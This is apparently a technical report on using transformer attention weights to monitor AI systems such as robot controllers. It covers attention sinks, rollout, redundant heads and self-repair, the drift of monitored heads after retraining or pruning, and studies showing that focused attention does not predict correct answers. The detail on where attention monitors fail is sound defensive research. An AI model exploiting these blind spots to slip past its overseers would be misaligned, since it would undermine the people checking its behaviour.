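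In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) worked out when different attention weights can produce the same output. In the example, the second set of weights is the first plus 0.3 × (1, −2, 1). Adding a multiple of this pattern changes neither the output nor the total weight. If the value vectors at n positions span r independent directions, n − r independent patterns leave the output unchanged, and at least n − r − 1 of them also keep the total at 1. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step along such a pattern never makes one negative.

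The number r cannot exceed the number of entries in a value vector, which is 64 in BERT, so alternative weights exist for any text of 66 tokens or more. With a head of the same size, an image of 196 patches has at least 131 independent patterns.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds to the definition the requirement that the head's queries and keys be able to produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to swapped weights on similar grounds. The weights may therefore be less free to vary than the count suggests.

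The same example helps explain why attention disagrees with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes by removing inputs or taking gradients. Let cⱼ be the score that position j's value would produce alone, so that the combined score is s = Σ aⱼcⱼ. Multiplying the weight by its gradient gives aⱼcⱼ. Removing position j and rescaling the other weights lowers the score by

aⱼ(cⱼ − s) / (1 − aⱼ)

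For the values 1, 2 and 3, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | First position | Middle position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Drop in score after removal | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Removing the middle position changes nothing because its value equals the weighted average. A removal test measures how far a position shifts the output from what the other positions would give, and that shift can be small even when the position's weight is large.

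Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau made a mathematical comparison of this kind in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), using a simple attention-based classifier. They found that attention and post-hoc methods give quite different results, and concluded that post-hoc methods capture more useful information despite their limitations. There is some reason for caution about the second conclusion, because the two post-hoc measures in the table also disagree about the middle position.

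To correct for weights that make no difference, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output:

effective attention = A − (projection of A onto the patterns that leave the output unchanged)

Both sets of weights in the example then become 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. In BERT, effective attention was identical to raw attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens and correlated with it less as texts got longer. Raw attention's large peak on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from vector lengths.

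Effective attention need not sum to 1, and its weights can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) therefore proposes a variant called "efficient attention", which removes a pattern only if doing so keeps the total at 1. In the example, it gives each position a weight of one third. The paper also includes a proof that no weight can become negative, but the proof is wrong. With the same three values and raw weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the method gives 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

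For the original weights, raw attention ranks the middle position first, effective attention ranks the last position first, and efficient attention has a three-way tie. Both corrected versions depend only on the value vectors and the head's output, so neither can show which position the head's queries and keys selected.

They also take more computation, because the value vectors change with every input and the monitor has to decompose them again each time. For 1,000 positions and 128-entry values, each decomposition takes roughly 16 million multiplications per head, which is manageable for one head but much less so for 1,024.

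Many monitors may work better without this correction. The raw weights that KNOWS uses can show which object the robot is targeting even if the head's output doesn't depend on that information, and the correction would discard it.

### Heads with nothing to read

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot switch off by giving every position a weight of zero. When nothing in the input matches the head's query, the weight goes to the first token in most language models.

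Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these positions attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run language models on endless text with limited memory, and the obvious method was to keep only the most recent tokens. With only the last 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but which tokens they were made little difference.

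*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of attention went to a sink, the marker at the start of the text. The paper also describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. The head puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the start marker otherwise. In the paper's example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. A large weight on a short vector adds almost nothing to the head's output, so the head has little effect when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

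In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues found that the first token in Llama 3 8B also has a short value vector. Sinks persisted when they fed the model random tokens, but did not appear in models of up to 1 billion parameters trained with an attention function whose weights don't have to sum to 1.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights have no fixed sum, can solve the task without putting any weight on the first token. For deeper softmax models, the proof guarantees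 only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

Sinks also occur elsewhere in a sequence. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 210 studies, lists them at separators, punctuation and, in image models, plain background patches. Models that combine images and text also have them on uninformative patches, according to *BOS Summary* (2026). High attention on an empty part of the table may therefore be unrelated to what a robot is going to do.

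The sink is still useful to the model, though. Su and colleagues describe evidence that it adds nearly the same vector for every query, so it works like a built-in constant. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop information from mixing too quickly across positions. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the network without the start marker. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models did better when the sink formed earlier in training. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) showed that removing an individual head that mostly reads the start marker barely changes accuracy, so such a head matters much less than the marker itself. A monitor can safely leave the sink out of its calculation, but the sink should remain in the model.

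### How a sink distorts attention signals

If a head divides its weight between a sink and four objects, with equal weight on each object, changing the sink's weight alone can change both attention share and attention entropy.

| Weight on the sink | Share of each object | Entropy | Entropy without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1 |

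A monitor that treats low entropy as a sign of focus would rate the last head as highly focused, although that head is almost switched off and gives the four objects equal weight. A monitor that raises an alarm when the target object's share of attention falls below a minimum might do so when only the sink had changed.

The correction leaves out the sink and rescales the other weights to sum to 1. This takes one sum and one division per position, so it adds almost no computation. The instruction-to-data ratio used to detect prompt injection already does something similar.

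If the sink holds 0.96 of the weight, however, rescaling multiplies all the other weights by 25, including their noise. A well-designed monitor would record no reading from such a head at that moment.

The monitor also has to locate the sink. In text it is usually the first token, but in images it can be any dull patch. Su and colleagues give a rule that flags a position if the total attention it receives from all queries exceeds some multiple of the average, and they mention 1,000 as a multiple from earlier work. The weights from each query sum to 1, so the average is always 1, and no position can receive more than the number of queries. A multiple of 1,000 therefore can't flag anything in a sequence of 1,000 tokens or fewer. A lower multiple would work, but it might also flag the mug that the robot is reaching for. Value length can help to tell the sink from the mug, since sinks tend to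 have short value vectors.

Developers can also build models that need no sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each head, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token:

output = g × Σ aⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is the value vector at position j. A head can now switch itself off by making g small. In models with 15 billion parameters, the average attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the gates added less than 2% to the running time. The models also performed better. But Qiu and colleagues trained them with the gates from the start, so this offers no quick repair for an existing robot model.

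A gate can also leave a large attention weight with little effect. The average gate value in these models was 0.116, and a weight of 0.8 multiplied by a gate of 0.05 gives an effective weight of only 0.04. Anyone who monitors a gated model therefore has to read the gates as well as the weights.

It is unclear how widely the result holds. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce the effect in models of about 1 million parameters, though results from such small models are weak evidence about large ones. They also describe Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters that has gated attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 layers keep a fixed-size memory and compute no softmax weights over positions. A monitor built on attention weights would therefore have no weights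 to read in about three quarters of such a model's layers.

### Deeper layers read mixtures

An attention map shows each weight on the word or image patch at that position, but after the first layer the weight applies to a mix of information from many positions.

Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT came from the token at its own position. The median was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token contributed more than the position's own token in 30% of cases. The position's own token still had a large share compared with an equal split, which would have given each token less than 2%, since the texts averaged 58 tokens. A simple learned mapping could also identify the original token from the last layer's vector 93% of the time. The vector therefore still indicates which token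 was at its position, but most of what a later head gets from it came from other tokens.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, traces the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer and mixes the resulting matrix Aₗ equally with the identity matrix I, because each layer also passes its own input along unchanged. It then multiplies the layers together:

rollout = ½(A_L + I) × … × ½(A₂ + I) × ½(A₁ + I)

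Suppose a two-layer model has three positions: a mug, a patch of floor, and an action token from which the model computes the robot's action. In the first layer, the floor patch puts 0.9 of its attention weight on the mug and 0.1 on itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the action token puts 0.8 of its weight on the floor patch and 0.2 on the mug. Rollout gives the mug a total of 0.28, with 0.10 coming directly and 0.18 through the floor patch. The floor patch gets 0.22 and the action token 0.50. An attention map of the second layer would highlight the floor, even though the mug contributes more by rollout's measure.

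Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the same weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow between each input and the output. In the example, that is 0.5 for the mug and 0.4 for the floor. Eggen and colleagues cite a proof that these flows are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result fairly among its contributors, and that raw attention weights cannot be. But these Shapley values divide the flow through the pipes, so the proof does not show that they fairly represent each input's contribution to the model's decision.

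Both methods use only attention weights, so they have the same problems with short value vectors and sinks. They also leave out the feed-forward networks and assume that every layer keeps exactly half of its input.

Barbero and colleagues derived an inequality that shows how much rollout-like products can establish. The sensitivity of a final vector to one input is at most

Cᴸ × (sum over all paths of the product of the weights along each path)

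where L is the number of layers and C bounds how strongly any one layer can amplify a change. The weights here are sums over heads with an extra term for the part that each layer passes along. This is only an upper limit, so a large sum does not prove that the input matters. A small sum proves little in a deep model either, since with C = 2 and 32 layers the factor in front is over 4 billion. The derivation also holds the attention weights fixed, as rollout does. A word that receives little weight itself but changes where other positions attend can therefore affect the output in ways that neither calculation captures.

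Rollout needs the weights of every head in every layer, all 500 million of them in the NaVILA example. Software such as FlashAttention saves time and memory by never storing all the weights, so a monitor would have to give up some of those savings. The multiplications for a single query take little compute by comparison, at about 32 million. Attention flow is far slower, because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each input over a network of roughly 16 million links. Neither method is likely to fit into the 0.7 milliseconds that the KNOWS filter has left in an average step.

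A monitor can avoid the mixing by reading a head in the first layer. This adds no overhead, but it works only if a first-layer head tracks something useful for safety.

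## Is it safe to read only a few attention heads?

Most attention monitors read between one head and a few dozen, out of the hundreds or thousands in a model. This saves time and avoids averaging over all heads, which did poorly in tests of faithfulness. But a transformer often has several heads that can do the same job, so the head a monitor reads may not be the one the model uses for a given input.

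### How to choose the heads

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) make the best case for reading only a few heads, in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*. They searched ten models that answer questions about images for localisation heads, which attend to the object that a phrase describes. They ran each model on 1,000 pairs of an image and a description, and recorded where each head attended from the last word of the text. They dropped the heads that gave too little of their attention to the image (less than 24% in one model). From the remaining heads, they listed the ten whose attention formed the most compact clusters for each pair. They took the three heads listed most often as the model's localisation heads.

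In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the combined attention of three heads was enough to draw a box around the right object in 87.2% of cases on a standard test. Shikra-13B, which was specially trained for this task, reached 87.8%, and the best earlier method without such training reached 65.0%. The heads also did about as well as a specially trained model on descriptions that require some reasoning. So specialised heads exist, and their role can carry over from one task to another.

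The same heads have to be used for every image, though. When Kang and colleagues picked the most compact heads separately for each image, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 67.4%. A head can focus sharply on something unrelated to the text, and this only becomes clear from its behaviour over many images. Reading more heads didn't always help. On a related test that scores overlap with the object's outline, the average over the ten models was 64.5 with one head, 67.1 with three and 58.9 with five.

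Kang and colleagues could check their heads against thousands of labelled objects. A developer who picks heads by how well they separate good runs from bad ones usually has much less data. Suppose the developer records 10 successful and 10 failed robot runs and calculates an AUROC for each of 1,024 heads. Even if no head were related to failure, about 12 would reach at least 0.8 by chance. The chosen heads therefore need to be tested on new runs, preferably from a different setting, because the most useful heads for detecting prompt injection differ from one dataset to another.

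### How many heads can a model lose?

Much of the evidence on redundancy comes from pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off each of the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder, one at a time. The full model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and half of those raised it. No removal changed it by much more than half a point.

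Michel and colleagues then removed heads in groups, starting with those whose output had the least estimated effect on the model's error. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable loss, but performance dropped sharply when they removed more. Keeping only the best head in one layer that linked the translation to the source sentence lowered the translation score by at least 13.5 BLEU points. Removing a head may therefore have little effect on its own but a large effect when other heads are removed too.

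Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) went much further in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-Russian translation model, which lowered its score by 0.15 BLEU, and 44 of 48 from a model for film subtitles, which lowered its score by 0.25. Retraining probably explains much of the difference from Michel and colleagues, who switched heads off in a finished model. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder during pruning, so the remaining heads could adapt.

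Researchers have also recently found many dispensable heads in language models. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL without changing any other weights. Perplexity on the benchmark that guided the pruning improved from 10.08 to 9.16, whereas removing 729 heads at random raised it to 146.82. When a different benchmark guided the search, it removed 558 heads, and the two sets differed. Some heads may matter for one task and not the other, or the searches may have kept different heads from a group of near-duplicates. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also cites evidence that a head's effect can depend on the context and on the other heads.

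Heads that attend mostly to an attention sink are natural candidates for removal. Sok and colleagues pruned the heads that attend most to the start marker. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 0.648 to 0.641 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.649 to 0.643 in Qwen3-4B. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy fell from 0.673 to 0.631 and its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55, so removing many of these heads can still harm a model.

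*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the surplus. In its simplified model, a transformer needs roughly one head for each hidden feature of the data. The surplus heads must still attend to something, even if it is irrelevant. If one of them happens to attend to a compact patch of the image, its attention map will look like a useful head's.

A dormant attention head may become active after retraining. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, found that 31 to 44% of the heads in the BLOOM language models attended mostly to the first token. Schallon reset 108 heads in one of these models and retrained only those heads, after which all of them attended to other tokens. Retraining on web pages lowered perplexity on other web pages from 32.42 to 29.30, but raised it on a separate set of prompts from 21.45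 to 29.59. It is therefore unclear whether the model had lost much performance while these heads were dormant.

### Readable heads and important heads

A developer might choose to monitor only the heads whose attention maps are easiest to interpret. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, warn that heads with readable patterns are often dispensable, while critical heads may be opaque. They cite Voita and colleagues for this, but that study found nearly the opposite. Heads that attended to neighbouring words or tracked grammatical relations were the last to be removed, and when only 17 of 48 heads remained, every readable function Voita and colleagues had identified was still present.

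*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives better support for the warning. It examines how GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, completes a sentence that first mentions Mary and John going to a store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Three "name mover" heads perform most of the final step. From the end of the sentence, they put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name and raise its score as the next word.

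Two other heads have attention maps much like those of the name movers, but they lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Another four heads mostly attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name. An engineer who saw only their attention might wrongly conclude that the model was about to answer "John". Wang and colleagues showed that these four heads matter but did not fully understand their attention patterns.

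The same model also has heads that look useful but normally contribute little. Four of them closely resemble name movers, and their purpose became clear only when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers.

### How self-repair works

Researchers often test whether a head matters by ablation, which means removing its output or replacing it with something uninformative. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages from similar sentences about other people. The score of "Mary" relative to "John" fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Eight backup heads had largely compensated for the loss, including the four that resembled name movers. Of the other four, two had previously attended to both names equally and two had favoured the subject's name.

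The compensation happens without retraining, while the model processes the sentence, because each layer responds to what earlier layers have added. Normally, a name mover adds information about "Mary" to the vector at the end of the sentence, and backup heads that read this vector attend less to the name. If the name mover's output is missing, the backup heads attend more to the name and copy it themselves.

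*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a second mechanism. One head in GPT-2 small mainly stops the model from repeating words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict another "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers the score of a second, so the model can predict "war" instead. In the name task, it lowers the score of "Mary" in the same way, because the name movers are copying a word already in the sentence. Without the name movers, the head has less to suppress, so it attends less to "Mary" and the score recovers.

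McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in the name task to this head and one similar head. These two heads stop opposing the name movers' work rather than taking it over. The rest of the repair came from other heads, and the researchers could not fully identify what activates the backup heads.

Both experiments used a small model and one type of sentence. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in ordinary text, using Pythia and several other families of language models. For Pythia-1B, they ablated heads one at a time over a million tokens. They compared each head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the score of the correct next token, with the actual change in that score:

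self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. Some heads had a large direct effect that hardly predicted what would happen when they were removed. Heads that read the previous token or continue a repeated sequence did not seem to show self-repair, though Rushing and Nanda call this evidence anecdotal.

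Some of the repair comes from normalisation rather than from other heads. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides the vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of that, and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The score then falls to 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, instead of 14.5, so the rescaling repairs more than half the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough guide.

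Individual neurons in the feed-forward networks also help compensate for an ablated head. Some normally cancel part of what the head adds, and they cancel less when it is ablated. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for at least a tenth of the loss from ablating one head.

### What redundancy means for a monitor

Self-repair makes ablation an unreliable way to validate a monitored head. If a developer ablates the head and the robot still picks up the mug, the head may be irrelevant, or the rest of the model may have compensated. Measuring the head's direct effect helps distinguish the two. Ablating several similar heads together also helps, although Wang and colleagues ablated a whole group and still saw little change.

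Nobody ablates heads in normal use, so these experiments do not prove that one head takes over another's task during operation. Rushing and Nanda describe more direct evidence that, in a wider range of text, GPT-2's backup heads sometimes copy names even when the model is intact. A monitor that read only the three name movers would miss those cases. A robot's model might similarly use one head to find its target on a tidy table and another on a cluttered one, although these studies did not test robots. The KNOWS filter would be especially vulnerable to such a change because it reads a single head.

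A head can be a good sensor even when it contributes almost nothing to the model's output, as with a backup head that attends to "Mary" when "Mary" is the right answer. A reliable correlation between the head's attention and the model's choice is enough for an alarm, but that correlation may break when the model makes a mistake. For example, a dispensable head could keep attending to the mug while other heads guide the arm towards a vase. Testing on successful runs would never reveal this, so the developer needs runs in which the model chose the wrong object.

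Reading more of the relevant heads reduces the risk, but finding all of them is hard. In an unusually thorough study of one simple task in a small model, Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together reproduce 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. They then searched for sets of these heads whose removal would affect the 26-head circuit and the whole model differently. The largest gap was 3.09, compared with an original preference of 3.56, so heads outside the circuit must be able to perform much of its function.

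Several heads are also not equivalent to several independent sensors. Engineers install duplicate sensors because the sensors are unlikely to fail at the same moment. Suppose three heads each pick the wrong object 10% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong 2.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but still 10% of the time if they all failed on the same images.

Heads in one model are likely to fail together because they share the same camera image, earlier layers and training. If glare makes a glass vase look like part of the table, every head receives that error. Kang and colleagues got a small improvement from combining three heads, which shows that heads can complement each other to some extent, but it doesn't justify multiplying their error rates as if they failed independently.

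### Do heads keep their roles when the model changes?

If the model stays the same, the important heads are fairly stable. Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time and compared the effects on two different sets of text. The correlations were above 0.5, so the heads that mattered most on one set tended to matter most on the other.

Similar roles appear in different models, but not necessarily in the same heads. Kang and colleagues found localisation heads in all ten of their models, but had to search for them in each one. McDougall and colleagues saw signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs in Pythia. But in a first look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found that some heads that directly influenced the answer did not attend to the two names. A developer who replaces a robot's model can therefore expect to find useful heads in the new one, but cannot assume that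 head 24 in layer 14 will have the same role.

Retraining a model can change which heads perform a given role. Voita and colleagues observed this directly as they pruned and retrained their translation models. Heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The study dates from 2019, however, and used small models.

Schallon's experiment shows that a head's attention can change even if its own weights do not, because the vectors it receives from earlier layers can change. Schallon retrained the 108 reset heads in BLOOM while keeping every other parameter fixed. Of about 200 untouched heads outside the main retraining zone, 76 changed their average attention to the first token by more than 0.05, and the largest change was 0.444. Two heads in the last layer switched from attending to the rest of the text to attending mostly to the first token.

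Resetting 108 heads is much more drastic than most fine-tuning, so ordinary updates may cause less change. Still, a developer cannot assume that a monitored head is safe to read just because an update did not modify it directly.

Pruning can also invalidate a monitor's threshold. In GPT-2-XL, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report that average attention entropy on memorised text rose from about 1.27 to 3.53 after pruning (not scaled to the usual maximum of 1). They suggest that the surviving heads became less focused. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the first average covers all 1,200 heads and the second only the 471 survivors. But the survivors' entropy did rise, because they could have averaged at most 3.24 before pruning, even if every removed head had zero entropy. An alarm for unusually diffuse attention might therefore go off more often after pruning, even though the model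 predicts text slightly better.

None of these experiments covers quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Quantisation is usually meant to preserve the model's behaviour, so heads may keep their roles more often than after retraining. But it can slightly change the inputs to every head, and a small shift can push a monitor that operates close to its threshold across it. The developer therefore has to repeat the head selection and the threshold tests on the quantised model that will run on the robot.

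## Does focused attention mean that the model is right?

A monitor can read the right attention heads and still fail, because a model can attend to the right object and answer wrongly. People who use attention maps often assume that this is rare, and trust an answer more when attention concentrates on one object than when it spreads across the image. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this the attention-confidence assumption and test it on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

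### A test of sharp attention

The questions included 1,000 each on whether an object was in a picture, on counting and on how objects were arranged, plus 90 open-ended ones. For each answer, Mann and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all heads and all tokens of the answer, which gave one map of the image per layer. They computed two attention signals from these maps. Spatial entropy was the entropy of attention over the image patches, and the cluster count was the number of separate groups formed by the patches in the top 30% of attention.

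Across 3,090 pooled samples, correctness had almost no correlation with the cluster count (0.001) or entropy (−0.012). The confidence intervals exclude correlations stronger than about 0.05 in either direction. If half the answers are right, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.53. A classifier trained on 11 attention features with the correct labels was right 52 to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

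On the object questions alone, the two signals had an AUROC of about 0.50 for every model, so pooling different kinds of question can't be the whole reason that no relation appeared between focused attention and correctness. It could be part of the reason, because scattered attention suits questions about a whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?" In a companion study, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) report that attention was scattered in about 22% of correct answers, mostly for questions of this kind.

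The models also made errors when their attention was well focused. In about 15 of 100 LLaVA failures, attention was focused tightly on the relevant object. In another case, PaliGemma was given a picture of a dog in a red collar and asked whether the dog was wearing one. It answered "No", even though its attention formed a single cluster on the dog, with lower entropy than in at least 85% of cases.

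### Necessary for the answer, useless as a warning

Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, so both models were using information in those patches.

A model can depend on seeing the object it attends to even if its attention is uncorrelated with whether its answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about a mug, and its attention lands on the mug every time, but it misreads what it sees in 30 cases. If someone covers the mug, nearly all the answers become guesses, so the model needs to see the mug to answer reliably. Yet attention looks the same in the 70 right answers and the 30 wrong ones, so no attention threshold can separate them. If attention had missed the mug in 5 of the 30 failures, an alarm for stray attention would have caught those 5 with no false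 alarms, but missed the other 25.

Removing a signal tests whether it is causally necessary, while comparing it between right and wrong answers tests whether it is predictive. A signal can have either property without the other. For example, a head can track the model's choice even if the model doesn't need that head.

The masking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither paper compares it with masking the same number of random patches. Masking also changes the image rather than the attention weights. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) tested the weights more directly by scaling down the attention on the relevant region in 100 image questions, and accuracy clearly fell.

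### Looking in the right place

Entropy and cluster count measure only how concentrated attention is, so a model that focuses sharply on the wrong object still gets an excellent score on both. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting sharp attention, but much weaker evidence about whether to trust the share of attention that falls on the relevant object.

The share of attention on the correct option does seem to have some predictive value. *Mind's Eye* (2026) measured it in 200 visual puzzles and found a correlation of 0.34 with accuracy, which rose to 0.41 after a correction for image tokens that attract attention whatever the question. These correlations correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.70 and 0.74, again assuming that half the answers are right. Park and colleagues saw the same contrast in their robot, where the share of attention on the correct object predicted success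 better than entropy did.

Other studies found much less difference in attention between right and wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used images in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. In several model families, the deeper layers gave the evidence far more attention than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting the attended regions in the image improved accuracy, which suggests that the models had attended to evidence they weren't using. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026), which studied models that read text from images, found only a modest gap in attention between correct and incorrect answers. In *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026), the attention curves for correct and incorrect answers overlap.

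An alarm based on attention share would probably beat guessing on some tasks, but it would miss many errors on all of them.

### Hidden states and repeated answers

Two other signals did much better in the same three models. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that reads the vectors inside the model and learns from labelled examples which ones precede a wrong answer. Self-consistency needs no access to the internals: the model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness, and the score is the share of answers that agree with the majority. Mann and colleagues report these AUROCs on the object questions:

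| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and cluster count | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Self-consistency, ten answers | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

When all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. But running the model ten times per decision is far too slow for most controllers, whereas the probe adds almost no computation to a single run.

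The comparison puts attention at some disadvantage, because averaging over the heads in a layer mixes any localisation head, like those Kang and colleagues found, with as many as 31 others. When Mann and colleagues gave a neural network the full maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA, it reached an AUROC of 0.725, even though these maps were also averaged over heads. Picking heads by their effect on the answer gave an R² of 0.08 for PaliGemma. The paper treats this as near zero, but it corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. *HaloProbe* (2026) likewise found that averaged attention was a weak predictor of invented objects, while the patterns in individual heads and layers were strong ones.

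Some of the figures also need checking. For each model, the June paper reports the same probe score, to three decimal places, on the 90 open-ended questions as on the 1,000 object questions. The companion study reports 0.834 for PaliGemma on the open-ended questions instead of 0.738. A linear probe on LLaVA's last layer scored 0.620, below the attention network, although the companion study recommends what appears to be the same layer. The sample size is also unclear. The number of questions is 3,090, so three models would have produced 9,270 answers, but the conference abstract by Mann and colleagues mentions more than 50,000 samples.

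None of this is evidence for entropy or cluster count, but it does make the probes' lead less certain. *HALP* (2026) supports probes. Its own averaged an AUROC of 0.89 across several vision-language models before the models had generated any text. But *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that plain confidence beat a probe in six of seven language models with more than 410 million parameters. In the June paper, confidence also beat the probe in three of six comparisons on two further sets of image questions.

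### Detecting hallucinations in text

A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or has no support in the input. Attention has a better record at detecting these in text. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that a model that invents details attends less to its source and more to its own words. For each head, they computed

lookback ratio = C / (C + N)

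where C is the average weight on a source token and N is the average weight on a token that the model has already written. If 500 source tokens share 0.6 of the weight and 20 new tokens share 0.4, the ratio is 0.06. After 100 new tokens, with the same shares, it is 0.23. The ratio can therefore rise just because the answer is getting longer, and a fixed threshold on one head would be unreliable.

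Chuang and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on the ratios of all 1,024 heads in LLaMA-2-7B. It detected hallucinated passages with an AUROC of 0.91 in question answering and 0.89 in summaries. When trained on one task and tested on the other, it scored 0.82 to 0.85, about as well as the best hidden-state probe. But these tests used passages whose start and end were already marked. When the classifier ran on every stretch of eight tokens, as a live monitor would, it scored only 0.66 on a new task.

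Later work shows that how well attention detects hallucinations depends on their type. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict or go beyond the input, from extrinsic ones, which are made up when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, was best at detecting extrinsic hallucinations, because the made-up answers tend to differ from sample to sample. Attention was better at detecting intrinsic ones. On passages that contradict themselves, the best attention method had an AUROC of 0.72 with Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.47 for semantic entropy, because the model kept giving the same unsupported answer.

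It is less clear that attention to the source produced this result. The method updates its confidence in each token as

α × token's probability + (1 − α) × attention × confidence in previous token

and the best version uses the average attention on an input token. For a 200-token passage, that average can't exceed 0.005, so by this formula nearly all of the score should come from the probabilities. Yet perplexity, which uses only the probabilities, scored 0.50 on the same test. An older version that reads attention to the previous token, and ignores the source, scored 0.71.

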